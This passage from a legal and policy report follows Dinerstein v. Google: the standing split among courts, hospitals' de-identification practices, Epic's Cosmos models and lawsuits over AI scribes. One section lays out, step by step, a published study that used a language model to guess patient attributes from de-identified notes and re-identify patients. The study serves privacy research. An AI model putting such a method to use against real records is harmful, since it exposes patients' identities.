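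The Ninth Circuit's position is unclear because *Perry* concerned a judge's promise about recordings of a trial, not an ordinary contract. Sykes counted the case as support for her position, while Bryant counted it against that position but quoted a sentence from the dissent to do so.

*Denning* is the clearest disagreement, though the patient in that case also lost. According to Midpage's summary, she had an implanted pain pump and sued a company for billing her insurer $120 a day for services she said she had not authorized. The Fifth Circuit accepted the alleged breach as an injury but dismissed the case because any damages would compensate for the insurer's loss, not hers. Sykes gave *Denning* little weight because the Fifth Circuit had relied partly on its own precedent and had not engaged with the reasoning of *Spokeo* and *TransUnion*.

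Several trial judges have since sided with the Fifth Circuit. Garmisa (2024) reported in the *Chicago Daily Law Bulletin* that a federal judge in New York had rejected the Seventh Circuit's approach seven weeks before Cooper did. Another New York ruling, *Eletson Holdings v. Levona Holdings*, followed that April. Privacy Security Academy's *Reading List for 5.10.24 Presentation* (2024) summarizes it as holding that an alleged breach without actual harm was enough.

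Cooper's case shows how much can depend on where a patient sues. In 2014, hackers broke into the systems of CareFirst, a health insurer, and took names, birth dates and subscriber numbers. Bloomberg Law's *CareFirst Members Win Class Status in Suit Over 2014 Data Breach* (2024) reported that Cooper let more than one million customers sue together for breach of contract, although they would probably recover only nominal damages. He treated the breach of contract itself as the injury, so he did not have to ask which customers had spent time or money protecting themselves, a question the Seventh Circuit's rule would have required him to ask. CareFirst had agreed that the customers had standing, so the parties did not argue the point before him. The D.C. Circuit refused permission to appeal in October 2024.

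The Third Circuit could have settled the question for its own region in July 2025 but did not. A former student had sued Rutgers Business School, alleging that it inflated the employment figures behind its ranking. In a non-binding opinion, *Lorenzo Budet v. Rutgers Business School; Rutgers University* (Bibas, 2025), two of the three judges found that he lacked standing because he had not plausibly shown that the figures changed the ranking or affected his own program. They did not discuss whether a breach of contract is enough by itself for standing.

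Judge Phipps, who dissented, thought a bare breach of contract was an injury. He argued that the Supreme Court built the modern injury test from the kinds of case that courts already heard at the founding and meant it to let in newer kinds as well, so judges should not use it to exclude the old ones. He also cited an April 2025 New York ruling, in a case brought by the insurance broker Marsh & McLennan Agency, in which the court noted that several courts had accepted a bare breach as an injury.

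The question was still open in January 2026, when Bryant described the federal courts as split and called for a uniform rule, which only the Supreme Court can impose on all of them.

### The end of Dinerstein's case

The Seventh Circuit changed Pallmeyer's judgment to a dismissal for lack of jurisdiction. It therefore never reviewed her finding that the University's licence looked like payment for the records, or her ruling that Dinerstein had no recoverable damages. Such a dismissal normally leaves a plaintiff free to bring the same claims in a court that has the power to hear them.

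Dinerstein could have tried again in Illinois state court, since Article III does not bind state courts. Sykes wrote that novel state-law claims belong there. She also saw no reason to disturb Pallmeyer's refusal to create an Illinois claim for breach of medical confidentiality, but the state's courts could have created one. His contract claim, though, would have faced the same Illinois rules on damages that defeated it in 2020.

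Dinerstein may not have sought Supreme Court review or sued in Illinois state court. The latest article listed on Law360's case page, *Matt Dinerstein v. Google, LLC, et al*, is from July 12, 2023, the day after the ruling. That is only weak evidence, because a legal news service could easily miss a new filing in a state court.

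## Training AI on patient records after the ruling, 2023 to 2026

### Two readings of the case

Lawyers who advise technology companies welcomed the Seventh Circuit's decision. In *Healthcare Data Privacy Class Action Rejected*, the law firm Morgan Lewis called it a "major victory" for anyone who wants to use health data for AI, among others. In a longer post, *Privacy Class Action Against Google, University of Chicago Medical Center Rejected*, the firm concluded that a company is not liable just because it could re-identify patients: "there must be some bad intent or actual bad act."

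There is a good argument for that position. A study like the one from 2018 needs the records of many thousands of people, and a hospital can't realistically ask them all for consent. If nobody ever identifies the patients, it is hard to say what they have lost. A class action on behalf of hundreds of thousands of patients could be expensive enough to stop hospitals from sharing records at all.

Morgan Lewis overstated the outcome when it wrote that Google and the University had avoided damages by "taking adequate precautions", and that there was "no evidence that the anonymization process was faulty". The case ended before either court examined the process.

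Health law scholars were more worried. *Big Data, Big Tech, and Protecting Patient Privacy* (Cohen and Mello, 2019) used the newly filed lawsuit to argue that HIPAA is based on outdated technology and that data sharing needs new governance. After the appeal, *Health Care AI and Patient Privacy* (Duffourc and Gerke, 2024) discussed the legal challenges that hospitals may face when they share patient records with for-profit companies, even if the records are de-identified.

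The best argument on the patients' side is that people outside the company would have trouble detecting re-identification. A patient needs some sign of it before he can sue, and only the company is likely to have one. The University could sue Google for breaking the data use agreement, but it would also have trouble finding out. A ban on re-identification protects patients much less if no outsider can tell whether the company is obeying it.

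The industry reading is right that this kind of lawsuit is now very hard to bring in the federal courts of Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, which the Seventh Circuit covers. But the court did not approve of training AI on hospital records, and the reading is wrong if it implies otherwise. A more careful account came from another law firm, Jones Day. Its *Vital Signs Digital Health Law Update* noted in December 2024 that courts had made no definitive rulings on health providers sharing patient data with AI companies, and that the outcome might depend on how thoroughly the providers anonymize the data.

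### What the rulings suggest hospitals should do

The two opinions together suggest four precautions, but they do not all have the same legal weight.

| Precaution | Its role in the case | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ban re-identification in the contract | Sykes relied on Google's promise when she found no imminent harm | Supports the appeals court's holding on standing |
| Describe research uses in admission forms | Sykes cited Dinerstein's consent when she rejected his overpayment theory | Supports the same holding, as one reason among several |
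| Document the de-identification method | Pallmeyer accepted that the records could be protected health information, partly because Dinerstein alleged that no expert had properly approved them | The appeals court did not review this |
| Check what the hospital receives in return | Pallmeyer thought that the licence to the trained models looked like payment | The appeals court did not review this |

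A hospital that shares fully de-identified data has to add the contractual ban itself, because HIPAA requires one only for limited data sets.

Admission forms have limits, because a general consent to research is not the specific written permission that HIPAA requires for a sale.

Documenting the method matters because de-identification software varies widely in accuracy. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a test on nursing notes in which one trained model found 39% of the names, while dictionary-based tools found 97%. A hospital that buys a well-known tool without testing it therefore doesn't know how well it works on its own notes.

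Details other than names can also identify patients. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) gives the example of children with cancer, where a named specialist clinic, a rare diagnosis and a service date can together identify a patient even after software has removed every identifier on HIPAA's standard list.

Patient data can pose a privacy problem even without names. Stempniak reports in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* that Weill Cornell Medicine in New York announced in November 2026 that people had put patient data into AI tools for research without permission. The data had no names or addresses but did include dates, diagnoses and medical record numbers, which a hospital must remove even from a limited data set. Weill Cornell had found no sign of misuse, but it suspended the research and asked for the data to be deleted.

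Some summaries made Pallmeyer's ruling on payment sound more final than it was. Mondaq (2020) wrote that the University's licence "constitutes a sale under HIPAA". Pallmeyer had found only that Dinerstein plausibly alleged a sale, and other judges do not have to follow her. Still, a hospital could avoid the problem fairly cheaply, either by accepting no more than its costs or by having a qualified expert approve the data first, which would take the data outside the sale rule.

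Doctors who buy AI products face a similar choice when the seller wants to train on their patients' data. *From Algorithm to Exam Room*, an article in a New York health law journal, discusses this choice for AI scribes, programs that write up medical visits. A doctor can ask patients for authorization, which the article calls "hit-or-miss", or require the seller to use only de-identified data. The article cites Dinerstein's lawsuit as a reminder that using de-identified data carries risks too.

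### Models trained on Epic's Cosmos database

Hospitals now share records for AI on a far larger scale than in the Chicago project. Epic, which makes electronic health record software, combines its customers' records in a database called Cosmos. By August 2025, Cosmos held the records of more than 300 million patients from 310 health systems, according to *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes Comet, a family of models that researchers at Epic, Microsoft and Yale built from these records.

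The team selected 118 million adults with regular care between January 2012 and April 2025, about a thousand times as many patients as in the 2018 study. They set aside 10% for testing and trained the models on the records of the rest, about 106 million people.

Comet predicts the next medical event in a patient's history, somewhat as a chatbot predicts the next word. Waxler and colleagues turned each patient's history into a sequence of diagnoses, test results, drug orders, procedures and gaps in time. Given a history, the model generates many possible futures, and the predicted risk of an event is the share of those futures that contain it. For example, if 15 of 60 simulated futures include a stroke, the predicted risk of stroke is 25%.

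The largest Comet model scored an AUROC of 0.77 for predicting a return to hospital within 30 days, against 0.72 for the best model the team built for that task alone. The 2018 models had scored 0.77 and 0.76 on unplanned readmissions. The patients and definitions differ, so the scores are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a thousand times more patients did not make readmissions much easier to predict. Comet handles a wider range of tasks than the earlier models. The team tested one set of models on 78 tasks without retraining it for each, and it generally matched or beat the specialized models.

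Epic (2026) has since described Curiosity, a newer family of models trained on records from more than 300 million patients. The company states that Curiosity contains no identifiable personal information and that researchers can use it without being able to extract patient data. Its announcement includes no test results for either claim.

#### The legal basis for the data

The contract for Epic's Cosmos database relies on the same part of HIPAA as the Chicago agreement. Under a North Carolina health system's version of Epic's *Cosmos License Agreement* (2025), the hospital sends Epic a "HIPAA Limited Data Set" covering all patient visits, with some exceptions. Epic and everyone who uses the database must promise not to identify or contact patients. The hospital confirms that it has the right to disclose the data, so it carries much of the legal risk if it doesn't.

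Hospitals and researchers often describe the data differently. Waxler and colleagues call the records "de-identified", and so did the hospital group Advocate Health (2026) when it joined Cosmos in February 2026. This is partly because researchers can work with different versions. According to Yale School of Public Health's *Epic Cosmos*, the data for researchers meet the standard for a limited data set, and a de-identified version also hides geographic information. On a July 2026 form for researchers at Dartmouth (2026), a project counts as using a limited data set if it needs full zip codes or full dates. But under Epic's contract, the records are still protected health information when they leave the hospital, as the Chicago records probably were.

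Comet used less revealing information than Google received from Chicago. Its training sequences had no clinicians' notes, gave the start of each history only to within five years, and showed the time between events in broad ranges. Someone who had only the sequences, and not the underlying records, could not use the method Dinerstein described to match one directly to a phone that arrived at a hospital on June 4.

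The contract gives hospitals less control than the University had. The University could have its records returned or destroyed, but a hospital that leaves Cosmos can't take its old data with it, because it has granted Epic and the other users a "perpetual and irrevocable" licence. Epic has to return or destroy the data only if it ends the service. Hospitals also agree, as far as the law allows, to cover the costs if their patients sue Epic over its oversight of the database.

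Pallmeyer's reasoning about payment could create a problem for Cosmos. Hospitals that contribute data can use it without a licence fee, and when a private company funds a hospital's research with the data, Epic may charge that company and share part of the money with contributing hospitals. If a licence to use trained models is payment for records, access to a database of 300 million patients might be too. Epic and the hospitals could answer that they are pooling records for everyone's benefit and that the agreement forbids selling them. But the ban would not settle the matter, because Pallmeyer applied HIPAA's definition of a sale, whatever the parties called their deal.

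#### What patients were told

The Epic agreement makes each hospital responsible for following the law but does not require it to tell patients about Cosmos, so what patients learn depends mostly on their hospital's privacy notice. The University of Michigan's *Notice of Privacy Practices 2026* (2026), for example, states that the university may share patients' information for research as "limited or de-identified data sets" without names, addresses or other direct identifiers. A careful reader would learn that sharing is possible, but probably not that a company might train a commercial model on the data.

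Researchers who interviewed people about health data sharing found that hospitals and companies mostly do not tell patients when they share or sell data, the medical journalist Kusterbeck reported. They also found that consent forms are unclear about how the data will be used.

### Can language models identify patients from their notes?

Dinerstein had no study of hospital notes to support his case. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, have since published one. They used 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a large New York hospital system, and removed identifiers with Philter, a standard program for that purpose. Then they tried to find the patients again:

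1. They trained a language model on notes from 80% of the patients to guess six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough, neighbourhood income and type of insurance, and the year and month of the note.
2. They ran the model on notes from patients it had not seen.
3. They searched a database of patients for everyone who matched the guesses.
4. They picked one person at random from the matching group.

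The chance of finding the right person depends on how often the group includes the patient and on how large the group is:

P(correct person) = P(patient is in the group) × 1 / (number of people in the group)

For example, if the group includes the right patient 25% of the time and contains 75 people, the chance of picking the right patient from it at random is 0.25 ÷ 75, or about 0.33%. The best result in the study was 0.34%, about 37 times higher than the 0.0091% achieved, at most, by always guessing the most common answer for each fact. In the test group of roughly 17,000 patients, 0.34% would be about 58 people.

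The model got the patient's sex right more than 99.7% of the time. It was also surprisingly good at guessing which borough a patient lived in:

| Text given to the model | AUROC for borough |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 0.59 |
| De-identified note | 0.78 |
| Original note | 0.83 |

Removing the identifiers only slightly reduced what the notes revealed about where a patient lived. Jiang and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable because the medical details that make notes useful also contain clues about the patient.

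The study makes the attack look easier than it would be in practice by assuming that the attacker has a database containing every patient and real notes with known answers to train on. Other choices probably understate the risk. The team used BERT, a small language model from 2018, and chose randomly from the final group, whereas a real attacker might search the web or social media. A current model with internet access might do much better, but the study did not test one.

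Jiang and colleagues also estimate that a 0.34% risk would expose more than 800,000 people across urban America. That number is not convincing, because more people in a larger population match the same six facts, which lowers the chance of picking the right one. The estimate would make sense only if the attacker already knew which hospital each note came from and had that hospital's patient list.

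#### Would this have helped Dinerstein?

Dinerstein had not explained what identifying information might remain in properly redacted notes. Jiang and colleagues show that ordinary medical text can be enough to narrow down who a patient is, which would have helped him address that weakness. The Chicago records also kept exact dates, so Google would not have needed a model to predict the month.

The study probably would not have given Dinerstein standing without some sign that Google had tried to identify him. A method that fails for more than 99% of patients, even with a complete database, does not show that identification is "certainly impending". The study also did not include the test Dinerstein needed, which was matching hospital dates to phone locations.

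The results could matter more in a dispute over whether a hospital de-identified its data correctly. Under HIPAA's expert determination method, the risk of re-identification must be "very small", but the regulation gives no number. A lawyer could argue that one patient in 300 is too many, and an expert could reply that almost no recipient has a full list of the hospital's patients.

### Routes still open to patients and regulators

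#### HIPAA enforcement

The Seventh Circuit's decision does not limit the federal health department, which can enforce HIPAA without a patient who has standing. The department could decide whether a licence to a trained model counts as payment, or whether notes with full dates need more protection. State attorneys general can also enforce HIPAA. In 2026, the law firm Baker Donelson pointed out in *AI Governance in Health Care* that HIPAA and state consumer-protection laws still apply, despite the Trump administration's efforts to override some state laws.

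#### Lawsuits over recorded visits

Recent patient lawsuits have been more about recordings of appointments than about old records. Many involve Abridge, an AI scribe that records and transcribes conversations between doctors and patients. EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* describes class actions against the Californian health systems Sharp HealthCare, Sutter Health and MemorialCare. Patients say nobody asked for their consent, although Abridge gives doctors a script for requesting it.

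The Sutter and MemorialCare case, filed in federal court in April 2026, relies on the federal wiretap law and proposes a nationwide class, according to the consultancy EisnerAmper (2026). Plaintiffs in such suits have asked for money, consent at every visit, and a way to delete recordings. In November, *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reported a similar class action under Pennsylvania's wiretap law.

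The case closest to Dinerstein's complaint is a class action against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio. In *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, Van Alstin reported in November 2026 that the hospital had allegedly let Abridge take recordings of the conversations off site and use them to improve its products.

These plaintiffs have an advantage over Dinerstein. They object to someone recording a private conversation without permission, so they do not have to show that anyone later identified them. Eavesdropping is also a long-recognized legal wrong, which should make it easier to meet the Supreme Court's test for intangible injuries. The claims are still allegations, and a win would have little bearing on hospitals that share existing records with names removed.

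Standing remains a problem in other health privacy cases. In April 2026 a federal judge in Missouri dismissed a lawsuit accusing Oracle Health of sharing patients' information with Google through tracking tools on patient websites. Bloomberg Law's *Oracle Health Defeats Patients' Suit Over Google Data Sharing* (2026) reported that the patients had not shown a concrete injury for their claims under privacy statutes. Someone suing over AI training data could easily meet the same objection, although this case did not involve AI training.

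#### Proposals to change the rules

HIPAA's approach to de-identified data has stayed the same. Research papers from August and November 2026 still describe the original rule's list of identifiers as the standard for sharing notes. The health department asked for public comments on speeding up the use of AI in clinical care, an early step well short of a proposed rule. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, or EPIC (2026), a privacy group unrelated to the software company Epic, replied in February 2026 by calling for stronger protection of patients' data.

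Jiang and colleagues propose tighter access controls for riskier data, and want hospitals to tell patients that de-identification reduces the risk of being identified but doesn't remove it. A surgeons' white paper, *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, contrasts HIPAA with European law, which still protects data if someone could reasonably re-identify the patient.

In *The need to develop health data transaction disclosure requirements* (2026), Crowson, Tan and Dunn argue that organizations should have to disclose their deals over health data. They also criticize systems that include patients who have not opted out in AI training. Disclosure would not give patients a new right to sue, but it would help them find out which company has their records and what the hospital received in return. Most of the people whose records went to Google had no way of knowing this,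 which was a basic problem in Dinerstein's case.
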